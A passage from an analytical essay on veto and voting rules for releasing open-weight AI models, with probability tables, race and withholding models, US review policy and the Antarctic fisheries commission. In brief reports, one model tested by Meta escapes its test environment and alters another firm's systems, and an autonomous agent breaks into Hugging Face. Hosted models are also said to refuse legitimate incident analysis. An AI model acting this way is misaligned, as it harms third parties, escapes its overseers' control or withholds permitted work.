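Each of these companies still decides for itself whether to publish, but the first to publish weights at a given level of ability makes the decision that counts. In November 2026 that was Moonshot, with Kimi K3.1 Pro. When Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public for four weeks. It scores higher than Ergo on Raschka's index, so anyone looking for a capable open model to misuse already had a better one.

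### Profit as a reason to release

Moonshot had a good commercial reason to publish Kimi K3. Three days after unveiling the model, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko explains that open weights let other organisations run K3 on their own machines, which spreads the model much further than Moonshot could alone and helps Moonshot compete with American companies. Moonshot may also believe that open models are good for the world, but it would have had a reason to publish even if it thought the release slightly harmful.

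To see the difference this makes, suppose a developer gains g from its own release, measured in the same units as V, and gives this gain as much weight as the common good. It then releases its AI model if V + d + g is above zero. The table gives the chance that at least one of five such developers wrongly releases its AI model when V = −1.

| Developers' aims | Each uses its own estimate | All average their estimates first |
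|---|---|---|
| Only the common good | 58% | 1.3% |
| The common good and a private gain of 1 | 97% | 50% |

Averaging developers' estimates almost eliminates the curse when they are public-spirited, but it leaves self-interested developers with an even chance of a wrong release. Better information wouldn't solve this problem, because a developer with a private gain of 1.5 would always release the model even if everyone knew that V was exactly −1, a case in which public-spirited developers never would. A remedy has to either change what the developer stands to gain, for instance by making it pay for the harm, or give the decision to someone without that interest.

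Rival developers are an awkward choice to hold a veto. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models that compete with Moonshot's K3. If OpenAI could veto a Moonshot release and did so, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had found a danger or wanted to keep its customers.

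Prestige and national advantage can also take the place of g. A government that wants the world to build on its country's models may favour a release that it expects to do some harm elsewhere. Another government may oppose the same release because it wants the world to build on its own country's models instead.

### Races to be first

The strongest private motive may be fear of what a rival will do. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans can. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Let A be the economic value of the technology, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, D the damage each side suffers if it isn't, and S the share of the value that goes to the follower. The expected payoffs are

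- leader: (1 − S)πA − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπA − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a developer compares leading with following, the term cancels out, and the developer prefers to lead as soon as

A > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the disaster does not appear in this condition. It does appear in the condition for the leader to make an expected profit:

A > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

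Suppose a technology is 80% likely to be safe, costs 10 to deploy, and does 100 in damage to each side if it goes wrong. If it is safe, the first side to deploy gains A and the follower gains nothing. Each side will try to deploy first once A passes 12.5, even though deploying has a negative expected value until A reaches 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the damage were 1,000, the race would still begin at 12.5, but deploying would have a negative expected value until A reached 262.5.

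Both sides in this race judge the payoffs correctly. At A = 20, they know that the leader can expect to lose 14 and the follower 20, and that both would get 0 if neither deployed. They race because each assumes that if it waits, the other will deploy. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts and can settle on mutual restraint if the harm from a disaster would exceed the value of the leader's advantage. The two models don't really conflict, because which one applies depends on whether each side can trust the other to hold back.

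A binding veto would therefore stop the race in the suicide region, because each side would block the other. But it would also stop it in every other case, because a follower who gets no share of the value still bears part of the risk and so always votes no. At A = 1,000, the follower would lose 20 and refuse, even though the leader would gain 770.

Tan's remedies are to make the leader share the prize or pay for the damage. By the formulas above, giving the follower 40% of the prize would move both thresholds to 62.5, the point at which deployment begins to benefit the two sides combined. The suicide region would then disappear without a veto. Tan concedes that liability has a weakness, since nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that left no courts, but argues that the prospect of it could still deter developers, partly because they can't tell in advance whether a faulty system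 would cause a moderate disaster or a final one.

The race model suits scaling up and closed deployment better than open release. It assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, but a company that publishes its weights gives much of the prize away. Moonshot, two or three months behind the leaders, could hardly win such a race by publishing its weights, and its behaviour looks more like ordinary competition for customers.

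### A different "unilateralist's curse"

Tan also uses the name "unilateralist's curse", citing Bostrom and colleagues, but for a different problem. If each developer believes its own system would be safer than its rival's, going first seems to protect the world from the rival's system. Tan therefore adds a "saviour premium" to the payoff from leading, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If a developer puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the premium in the example above is 10. This offsets everything the developer expects to lose by deploying, so it wants to go first even if the technology is worth very little. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

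Bostrom and colleagues' unilateralist goes ahead because it overestimates the value of the step. Tan's developer can be quite sure that deployment is bad for the world and still deploy, because it expects its rival to do worse. In the original model, anyone is less likely to take a more harmful step, whereas in Tan's model a larger disaster increases the saviour premium and makes the developer more eager to go first.

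There is some overlap. The two developers can't each be safer than the other, so at least one is wrong, and comparing their safety records might correct the mistake. If they agreed on an estimate of 75% for both, the premium would disappear, but the original race would remain. Rivals who already agree that deployment is bad for the world would gain little from voting on that question. Each needs some assurance that the other will stop too.

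The AI race, which people often cite as evidence of the unilateralist's curse, is a separate reason to want binding agreements such as a veto, and possibly a stronger one. But the voting calculations for common values don't show how such an agreement should be worded, and learning to discount its own optimism will not help a developer caught in a race.

### When developers make the same mistake

The curse is worst when developers err independently. AI developers read the same research, run many of the same tests and train their models on much of the same text, so their errors are probably correlated. But they have reached opposite conclusions about open weights, so their errors can't be identical.

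The next table covers the cases in between. It again assumes five members, and each model is equally likely to have V = +1 or V = −1. A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variance in each member's error comes from a component all five share. The three middle columns give the share of harmful models released.

| Correlation | Anyone may release | Majority | Unanimity | Unanimity is the best threshold for loss ratios of about |
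|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3.1% | 0.01% | 150 to 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% | 1.5% | 6 to 39 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 14% | 5.3% | 2.5 to 13 |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | every rule gives the same result |

The curse weakens as the correlation rises and disappears at a correlation of 1, where no voting rule can improve on a single developer. Requiring unanimity also blocks fewer good models as the correlation rises. It blocks them as often as free choice releases harmful ones, so its rate of wrong blocks falls from 58% to 41% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 30% at 0.8.

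The last column is more surprising, and it strengthens the case for a veto. When members err independently, four yes votes against one no give odds of 149 to 1 that a model is good. When their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same votes give odds of only 6 to 1, because the four may all have trusted the same faulty test. At a loss ratio of 20, for example, one dissenter should then be enough to stop a release, whereas requiring four votes out of five would be the better rule if errors were independent.

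But correlated errors also make five yes votes weaker evidence. If a wrong release is more than 39 times as bad as a wrong block, a group with this correlation should release nothing until it has better evidence. For an advocate who believes that a wrong release is thousands of times worse, correlated errors therefore support a ban rather than a veto. They also reduce the effect of adding judges. Even an unlimited number of judges, voting by majority, would release 8% of harmful models if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

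A bias that all members share is worse, because it pushes their judgement the same way on every model, and no voting threshold corrects it if they don't know about it. Suppose a standard test misses some danger and leads everyone to overrate each release by 2. A harmful model with V = −1 then looks like a good one with V = +1. Five members deciding by majority would release it 97% of the time. Under a unanimity rule they would release it 42% of the time, compared with 0.01% without the bias. If an exaggerated fear instead led everyone to underrate each release by 2, a unanimity rule would block practically every good model.

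Outside testers can prevent shared mistakes, but they can also cause them. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) traces the access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the independent firm that ran the test. Any developer that relied on the same set-up would have had the same fault. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six American companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If they all choose the same auditor, they will share its blind spots. A unanimous yes would be much better evidence that a release is safe if the auditors used different methods.

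### Developers outside the agreement

So far, every actor capable of releasing a model has had a vote. The results below instead assume that only four of the five developers bind themselves to a unanimity rule, while the fifth releases a model whenever its own estimate is favourable. They also assume that the developers' errors are independent.

| Developers outside | Harmful models released | Good models blocked |
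|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 58% |
| One | 16% | 8% |
| Two | 29.5% | 1% |
| Three | 42% | 0.1% |
| All five (no agreement) | 58% | 0.01% |

With one developer outside the agreement, the chance of a wrong release at V = −1 is about 16%, the same as if that developer were the only one. The four members have cut the risk from 58%, a worthwhile reduction, but even a complete ban on their own releases would not lower it further. Requiring three of the four members' votes instead of all four would raise the risk only to 17% and reduce the share of good models blocked from 8% to 2%. The veto therefore adds little to the benefit of having an agreement.

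The 16% risk applies if the outsider is a typical developer, which is optimistic. The developer that stays out will probably be the one that expects to be outvoted most often or that gains most from releasing models. If it gains 1 from its own release, as in the earlier example, the risk is 50%.

An agreement among the leaders would still delay the spread of a dangerous ability. If the outsider trails by two to seven months, the members can hold the ability back for about that long, which would give defenders a head start like the one Landolt and colleagues modelled.

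### National law and the American review

A government can compel every developer in its territory to take part. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that obeying national law only moves the problem from developers to states. Each state will allow what its own regulator thinks is safe, so the most permissive state will decide for the rest.

The move may still help a lot, because frontier developers outnumber the states that host them. If two regulators replaced five companies as the deciders and judged no better, the chance of a wrong release at V = −1 would fall from 58% to 29%. If the regulators' errors were half as large as the companies', it would fall to 4.5%. A regulator that simply deferred to its domestic developers would bring no such gain.

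The United States has begun to review models before release, but the review seems to exclude open-weight models, for which the premise of irreversibility is strongest. Roll Call reported that by June 2026 President Trump had signed an executive order to set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The White House completed the framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, had still not published the text on 10 September. MacCarthy wrote in August that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, and attributed this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group. That was before the companies' September commitment, so the exclusion may have changed.

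If the exemption for published weights still stands, the government reviews hosted models but not models with published weights, even though a developer can withdraw only the hosted ones. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, which put Muse Spark 1.1 on its own servers and planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. It would be odd if publishing the weights exempted the newer model from review.

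The September commitment doesn't close the gap. Duball describes it as self-regulation based on independent audits and internal controls, and only the six companies signed it. Neither Amazon, which released the strongest American open-weight model in December, nor any Chinese developer did.

MacCarthy rejects the usual objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards afterwards. People can also get around a closed model's safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning, MacCarthy argues, and this is no reason to leave them out. The reply is only partly convincing, because the owner of a closed model can at least cut off a user's account. A better answer would be to test the open model with its safeguards removed and base the release decision on what it can do then.

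Congress has begun to consider a compulsory system. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations for testing. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the present review is less voluntary than its name implies. MacCarthy also thinks the review is not fully voluntary, because companies that refuse to cooperate face the threat of export controls. The bill is not yet law, and it would reach the releases that matter most only if its approval requirement covered open weights.

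A rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which makes it the only current bill that deals directly with scaling up. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That is several times as long as open-weight developers would need to match today's closed frontier at the lags Raschka measured.

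None of these proposals gives companies a veto over each other. Under the MONITOR Act, both the developer and the government would have to approve a release, much like in the hierarchy that Sah and Stiglitz described. To compare such a licence with a veto among companies, suppose four of the five developers are American and the fifth is abroad, where neither system applies.

| System for the four American developers | Harmful models released | Good models blocked |
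|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 58% | 0.01% |
| All four must agree | 16% | 8% |
| Licence from a regulator as accurate as one developer | 23% | 2.5% |
| Licence from a regulator with errors half as large | 17% | 0.4% |

A good regulator would prevent nearly as many wrong releases as a veto held by all four companies, and would block far fewer good models. This assumes that the regulator's errors are independent of the developers', which requires it to run its own tests instead of relying on theirs. The regulator would also have less commercial interest in the decision.

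Neither system gets below 16%, because of the developer abroad. Some people conclude that restricting open models is futile. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would make a dangerous model harder to find and run, as bans on other illegal goods do. It might discourage casual misuse but wouldn't stop a foreign government or a well-equipped criminal group, which would need only one copy.

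MacCarthy proposes that the United States reach foreign developers by making its safety tests a condition of access to the American market for all models, open and closed, foreign and domestic. Exempting open models gives up that leverage before negotiations with China have begun. Moonshot wants American customers, so the condition might influence its decision to publish. It would have less influence on a developer that publishes for national advantage, and for such a developer the United States would need an agreement with the Chinese government.

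## How a veto stops beneficial steps

A veto that every developer respects would solve the problem of outsiders, but it would also let any member stop a step, so the outcome would depend on whoever has the lowest estimate of the step's value. Bostrom and colleagues call such cases "formally equivalent" to the original curse, in which the outcome depends on the highest estimate. They give the example of the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld promised to release if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld. Similarly, a single signatory can block a treaty that takes effect only when all of them have ratified it.

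### The most pessimistic member decides

Suppose a step does net good, with V = +1. A single member wrongly rejects it 16% of the time. If N members each have a veto, the step passes only when none of them makes this mistake, so the chance that they wrongly block it is 1 − F(V)^N. The last column of the table shows the value a step needs for a 50% chance of passing.

| Members with a veto | Steps blocked at V = +1 | Value needed for an even chance |
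|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.13 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.50 |
| 20 | 97% | 1.82 |

If any one of twenty members can veto a step, the step must be worth nearly twice the typical error in a member's estimate of its value to have an even chance of passing.

A group can at least vote again after wrongly blocking a release, but it can't take back weights it published by mistake. If all five members of a group must approve, and each makes fresh, independent errors in every vote, a good step has a 42% chance of passing in each vote and an 81% chance of passing in at least one of three. A harmful step would pass in at least one of the three only 0.03% of the time. Three unanimous votes would block about as many good models as a single vote requiring four approvals, and release far fewer harmful ones. This is a good argument for a veto, but it requires new evidence before each vote, because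 a member who keeps the same mistaken view will keep blocking. In a group of twenty, even three fresh votes would pass only 9% of good steps.

The same symmetry appears in arguments about online censorship under the name "heckler's veto", a term that usually refers to silencing a speaker by shouting them down. An author who posts something that other forum members think dangerous is acting alone, but so is a reviewer who can suppress a post single-handedly and does so against the judgement of the other reviewers. A vote among the reviewers would deal with both problems. Objections to dangerous information are hard to judge because explaining the danger can spread it. If an AI company blocked a release after finding a new route to a pathogen, it could not safely publish its reasons, and outsiders would see only an unexplained refusal.

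Another name for the problem comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) calls it the "bureaucrat's curse", crediting Nick Beckstead. He describes people who ask for feedback on a plan, hear one strong objection and feel it would be irresponsible to go ahead, even when they should. He recommends following the median view rather than the most optimistic or most pessimistic one.

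MacAskill also observes that people get public criticism for projects that go wrong, but rarely for failing to start one that would have gone well. This would make veto holders more cautious than their own estimates justify. If each of five members votes yes only when its estimate exceeds 0.5, to allow for the blame it might face, the share of good models blocked at V = +1 rises from 58% to 84%.

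Later events also show that the pessimists may be right. Much of the money the post discusses came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that same year. *Time* afterwards reported that leaders of the movement had received repeated warnings about the exchange's founder.

### What counts as doing nothing

A rule that requires everyone's consent for a step has to define what counts as a step. For open weights the answer seems obvious, since publishing is the step and keeping the weights private is doing nothing. Other decisions are harder to classify. If five developers are considering whether to pause a training run, the rule could require consent either to continue or to pause. The table shows the results in each case if the developers make independent errors, with V = −1 for a harmful run and V = +1 for a good one.

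| What needs all five votes | Harmful runs that continue | Good runs that stop |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing | 0.01% | 58% |
| Pausing | 58% | 0.01% |

If developers must agree unanimously to continue the run, a single worried developer can stop it, but if they must agree unanimously to stop, a single confident developer can keep it going. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore decide who holds the veto by choosing which question is put to the vote.

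The asymmetric veto always favours the more cautious option, because one member can start a pause but all must agree to end it. If the members review the pause regularly and form fresh judgements each time, five members will take 2.4 reviews on average to agree to resume a good training run, and twenty members will take about 32. With annual reviews, the larger group would pause the run for about 32 years on average, which is close to a permanent ban that the group never voted for.

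It is not always clear whether releasing or withholding a model is more cautious. For example, a model might find security flaws and write fixes for them. If attackers can already find the same flaws, withholding the model leaves some computers exposed when it could have protected them. One member could block its release if the veto rule covered all capable models. Exempting defensive tools would let the developer publish it without asking, although the same skills would help attackers. A member could even argue that publishing a fix needs consent, since attackers can learn from it.

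An advocate of vetoes might reply that the irreversible option should need consent. This rule works fairly well for open weights, since a developer can publish them later but can't recall them. It works less well when delay also does permanent damage. If a security fix comes late, for example, hospitals can't take back patient records that thieves have already stolen. A long pause might also be hard to reverse if a less careful rival took the lead in the meantime.

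AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that powerful open models should be permitted by default, unless they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce, and that restrictions should rest on evidence that meets a minimum standard of confidence. Otherwise, it argues, everyone would have to rent capable AI from a few companies without being able to inspect or adapt it. It counts over 38,000 models that developers have derived from Mistral's models, 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. These figures show that people use open weights heavily, but they don't measure how much good the models do.

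The commentary accepts that governments could require outside tests before release. It also relies on the premise that the best models of August 2025 gave malicious users only negligible advantages, which is weaker now that Moonshot has published a model with strong hacking skills. Still, its argument shows that non-release needs to be justified even when it is the default, because calling it "doing nothing" ignores the people who would have used the model.

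### Whom withholding delays

The harm from wrongly blocking a release depends partly on who can get a similar model elsewhere. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models two main groups, each of which has to wait for an adequate substitute if a developer withholds its model. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a comparable foreign one. Defenders, including the many independent people and organisations that maintain software, often lack these options.

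The wait is random. Group i finds a substitute at a constant rate λᵢ per year, so its average wait is 1/λᵢ years. Commey's illustrative baseline gives attackers a rate of 0.95 and defenders a rate of 0.70, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The model counts access sooner as worth more than access later, using a discount rate ρ. A group's total discounted access under restriction is then

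Aᵢ = λᵢ / (ρ(λᵢ + ρ))

According to Proposition 1, restricting a model gives attackers more discounted access than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, immediate release would give each group 2.86 units of discounted access. Restriction reduces this to 2.09 for attackers and 1.90 for defenders, so attackers lose 27% of their access and defenders lose 33%.

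After one year at the baseline rates, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have found a substitute for a withheld model, compared with 50% of defenders. Releasing the model would therefore add capability to a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But Commey also includes opportunistic attackers, who have few skills and almost no access to substitutes, so nearly all of them would gain the capability only through release. If attackers instead found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release would add 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders after a year.

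A security incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can hamper defenders. Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems, and it wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey recounts that commercial hosted models refused the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, as the main driver of the intrusion. The incident is evidence that open models can be useful to defenders in an emergency, though Commey cautions that it doesn't show that publishing weights would have prevented the attack. Anyone deciding whether to veto a model's release would have to weigh the loss of this help to defenders.

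Commey ranks the policies by a welfare score that accounts for benefits, misuse and a one-time loss for releasing weights that nobody can withdraw. The next table gives each policy's baseline score (higher is better) and how often it ranked first across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Release policy | Score at baseline | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
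| Early access for chosen defenders, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

A veto that nobody ever lifts amounts to controlled access at best, and controlled access was the best policy in fewer than a fifth of the combinations. That share depends on the ranges Commey chose, so it should not be read as a probability. It was 7.7% with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It also rose from 2.5% where opportunistic misuse was lowest to 38.2% where misuse was highest. The exact shares are less useful than the finding that each policy is best in some combinations, which means that no fixed answer, including permanent refusal, suits every model.

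An advocate who fears a catastrophe can accept Commey's model and still favor a veto. At the baseline, the loss from being unable to recall safeguarded open weights is only about 40% of the discounted benefits of releasing them. But Commey leaves the user to supply the harm from extreme outcomes, and accepts that if it is large enough, controlled access is the better policy however quickly attackers find substitutes.

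The veto also affects how quickly people find substitutes. Commey cites July 2026 cybersecurity tests in which the UK AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models comparable to closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Attackers and defenders may therefore wait less than the baseline assumes. But those substitutes exist because companies like Moonshot keep publishing weights. A veto that bound all of these companies would lengthen the waits, so it would hinder both attackers and defenders more than one developer's refusal would. A veto that left out one such company would have little effect on either group after a few months.

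### Blocking to win concessions

A member may also veto a step it considers beneficial, holding out for concessions in return for its agreement. Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 10 to each of four countries and 2 to a fifth. The fifth country has no doubts about safety, but it threatens to veto the release unless the others give it concessions worth 20. The four would still gain 20 in total if they agreed, so they may well do so. If they think the country is bluffing and refuse, and it then carries out its threat, all five lose a release they wanted.

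The other four can try the same thing. If each of the five demands 12, the demands total 60, but the release is worth only 42, so no deal can satisfy everyone. Under a threshold of four votes, a single holdout has little power, because the others can go ahead without it. A separate veto option on the ballot helps members express honest doubts, but it would not solve this problem, because a holdout would use the veto.

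In the original model, members block steps only by mistake, so the most beneficial steps are the least likely to be vetoed. A group of five would block a step worth +3 less than 1% of the time, because members would rarely think it harmful. A holdout, however, prefers to threaten these steps, because the other members have the most to lose and will offer the most to avoid a veto.

Outsiders can find it very hard to tell a holdout from an honest objector. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto resolutions. The Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the UN, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks. Such an argument may express a sincere judgement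 about the common good, a national interest or both.

AI developers would have plenty to bargain over. A company could withhold consent until a rival gave it early access to a model, and a government could withhold consent until another government relaxed its chip export controls. Either could cite safety as its reason.

### Consensus in the Southern Ocean

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) shows how a veto can work over many years. It sets the rules for fishing around Antarctica and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that the members, 26 countries and the European Union, committed in 2009 to a system of protected areas across the Southern Ocean. Seventeen years later they have created two, one off the South Orkney Islands and one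 in the Ross Sea.

The Ross Sea protected area took five years to agree. The United States and New Zealand proposed it in 2011, as Dialogue Earth reports, while China and Russia questioned the case for closing large areas to fishing. China prevented progress on protected areas in 2014, and Russia blocked both the Ross Sea plan and another for East Antarctica in 2015, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nations Miss Historic Opportunity to Protect Antarctic Waters* (2015). Russia dropped its opposition in October 2016. The area covers more than 1.55 million square kilometres, about the size of Britain, Germany and France combined (Parry, *Deal struck for world's biggest marine reserve in Antarctica*, 2016).

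The supporters won this agreement by adding a zone for krill research to satisfy China and accepting a time limit to satisfy Russia. (Krill are small crustaceans that whales, penguins and seals eat.) The Wilson Center's *A Pyrrhic Victory in Antarctica?* reports that in the closed talks China tried to limit the protection to 20 years and Russia to 10. The members settled on 35 years.

China and Russia may have been holding out, or they may have had honest doubts. According to the Wilson Center article, China's chief negotiator said that the proposed boundaries lacked a clear scientific basis, an objection that a member with the same values as the others might raise. A research zone could help settle such doubts, but a time limit does nothing to correct a badly drawn boundary. Ogmius Newsletter explains the time limit as a concession to countries that wanted access in the future. *Reaching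 consensus for conserving the global commons*, by Brooks, Crowder and colleagues, attributes the delays and the eventual agreement to a mixture of economic interests, geopolitics, lost trust, high-level diplomacy and compromise, so honest error is at most a small part of its explanation.

Private interests also explain the pattern of objections better than the curse does. If 27 members made independent errors like those in the table above, about four would object to any given proposal worth +1, and the objectors would change from one proposal to the next. But *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (Walters, 2026) reports that the same two countries, China and Russia, have blocked most of the proposed areas over some 15 years.

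CCAMLR has agreed on no new protected area since the Ross Sea. Chile and Argentina first proposed one around the Antarctic Peninsula in 2017, and Heath says that more than 150 scientific studies now support it. The 2026 meeting in Hobart, Australia, ended on 30 October without agreement on protected areas or new krill rules, the tenth such year in a row (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). Campaigners quoted in Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) still hope to break the deadlock in 2027. A new proposal, which Walters says is attributed to China, would create a protected area in the Cosmonauts Sea. It includes a model of protection that China is also trying to write into the commission's general rules.

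The krill fishery shows how much a veto's effect depends on the default. An older rule had spread the catch over several areas to limit fishing in the waters where predators feed. When it came up for renewal in 2024, China and Russia blocked it. The rule's supporters needed everyone's agreement to keep it only because it was due to expire. El Ciudadano's *Urgent Call for Moratorium on Antarctic Krill Fishing* reports that ships then concentrated on the Antarctic Peninsula and reached the annual limit of 620,000 tonnes early in 2025, for the first time. In 2026 they reached it on 12 August, more than three months before the end of the season, according to Walters (2026), in *The krill crisis*.

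The Ross Sea area may face the same problem. According to MPAtlas, a database of marine reserves, the area's main zone will stay protected after 35 years only if the members agree by consensus to continue it. A country that wants to fish there would now need everyone's consent to end the protection early, but when the term runs out, it will be able to end the protection by refusing to renew it.

Consensus has also protected the krill to some extent. Countries that want a higher catch limit need everyone's agreement too, and the limit has stayed in place. The members do agree on less contentious matters, and in 2025 they renewed dozens of conservation measures and adopted a new one against illegal fishing, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). A country that lost a majority vote might also leave the commission and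 fish as it pleased, so requiring consensus may help keep every country in.

An AI agreement modelled on CCAMLR would favour release. Developers could publish weights until the members agreed on a restriction, so one member could keep publication legal for everyone by blocking a restriction, much as one fishing country can keep an area open. The asymmetric veto reverses this default, so its deadlocks would leave models unpublished. CCAMLR's history doesn't show which kind of deadlock would do more harm, but it suggests that deadlocks can last a decade or more when members have continuing commercial interests in the outcome.

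### Galileo, Ellsberg and the mavericks

Some beneficial steps would fail in almost any vote. The 2013 version of the unilateralist's curse paper conceded that its principle of conformity might imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth goes round the sun. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the 2016 version dropped this passage but kept the case of Daniel Ellsberg. Ellsberg gave the press the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the hopeless American position in the Vietnam War. Most of the other people with access to these documents presumably thought that leaking them would do harm.

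The post adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov to the list. Petrov was a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American nuclear missiles to be false and did not report it as a real attack. He is an odd choice for an argument against restraint because, although he acted alone, he acted to stop a step, as a veto holder would. His example supports the idea that one doubter should sometimes be able to block an irreversible decision.

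The other cases are evidence against majority voting as well as unanimity. Most of the churchmen who judged Galileo would also have voted against him. Suppose all five members of a group underrate a new idea by 2 on average, so that a step worth +1 seems to be worth −1. The step still goes ahead 58% of the time if anyone may act alone, but only 3% of the time under majority rule and 0.01% under unanimity. When a whole society shares a prejudice, the freedom to act alone is very valuable, and even majority voting removes most of that value.

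Bostrom and colleagues reply that the result depends on who votes. People with security clearance would have stopped Ellsberg, but a wider group that included ordinary citizens might have supported him. This reply supports majority rule more than it supports a veto. Citizens added to a majority vote could outnumber the officials, but under a unanimity rule each official could still block the leak, and every new voter could block it too. Likewise, giving votes on AI model release to researchers or poorer countries that want open models could change a majority decision, but it could not overcome one developer's veto.

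They also argue that if other pressures once held people back too much, the curse may have done good by offsetting them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* responds that such pressures still exist, including conformity, loyalty to friends, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. These probably discourage an employee who disagrees with an AI company's policy, but they don't describe the situation of the company itself well, because it may win customers and prestige by publishing its weights. If the pressures on AI developers favour release, the curse makes the imbalance worse.

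Readers of the post also questioned the historical cases, commenting that Galileo and the Church did not share an idea of the common good, and neither did Ellsberg and many of the officials around him. The curse is about people who share one, so it may not apply to either case. A veto would still apply, however, and would have given the Church the power it wanted. Anyone choosing veto holders for AI therefore has to consider what each of them wants, as well as how good their judgement is.

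The other doubt was whether Galileo's example applies to technology. A book has an effect only if readers choose to act on it, so many other people judge an author's claims before a mistake can do harm. Galileo's critics could check his claims and reject them. But a single malicious user can do harm with an open-weight model that can help make a pathogen, without anyone else's agreement. Galileo's case is therefore a poor guide to publishing such a model, although it may be a good guide to publishing AI safety research, which other scientists can test before anyone relies on it.

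Joseph Rotblat's case is a closer precedent. In 1939, as Bostrom and colleagues recount, the Polish physicist realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He first resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set the British atomic bomb project in motion. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to share the idea, but by the time Rotblat revised his own estimate of that decision's value, he could no longer reverse it.

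## Voting rules for a joint AI project

Developers or governments could build advanced AI together instead of voting on each other's releases. They would own a single set of weights and need a rule for deciding what to do with it. Most designs for such a project include little detail on voting. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes the most detailed rules in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

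MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite network. He expects to be wrong about many of the specifics and doesn't plan to take the idea further. But his draft treaty gives vote shares and thresholds, so readers can work out who could block which decisions.

### Nine founders

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

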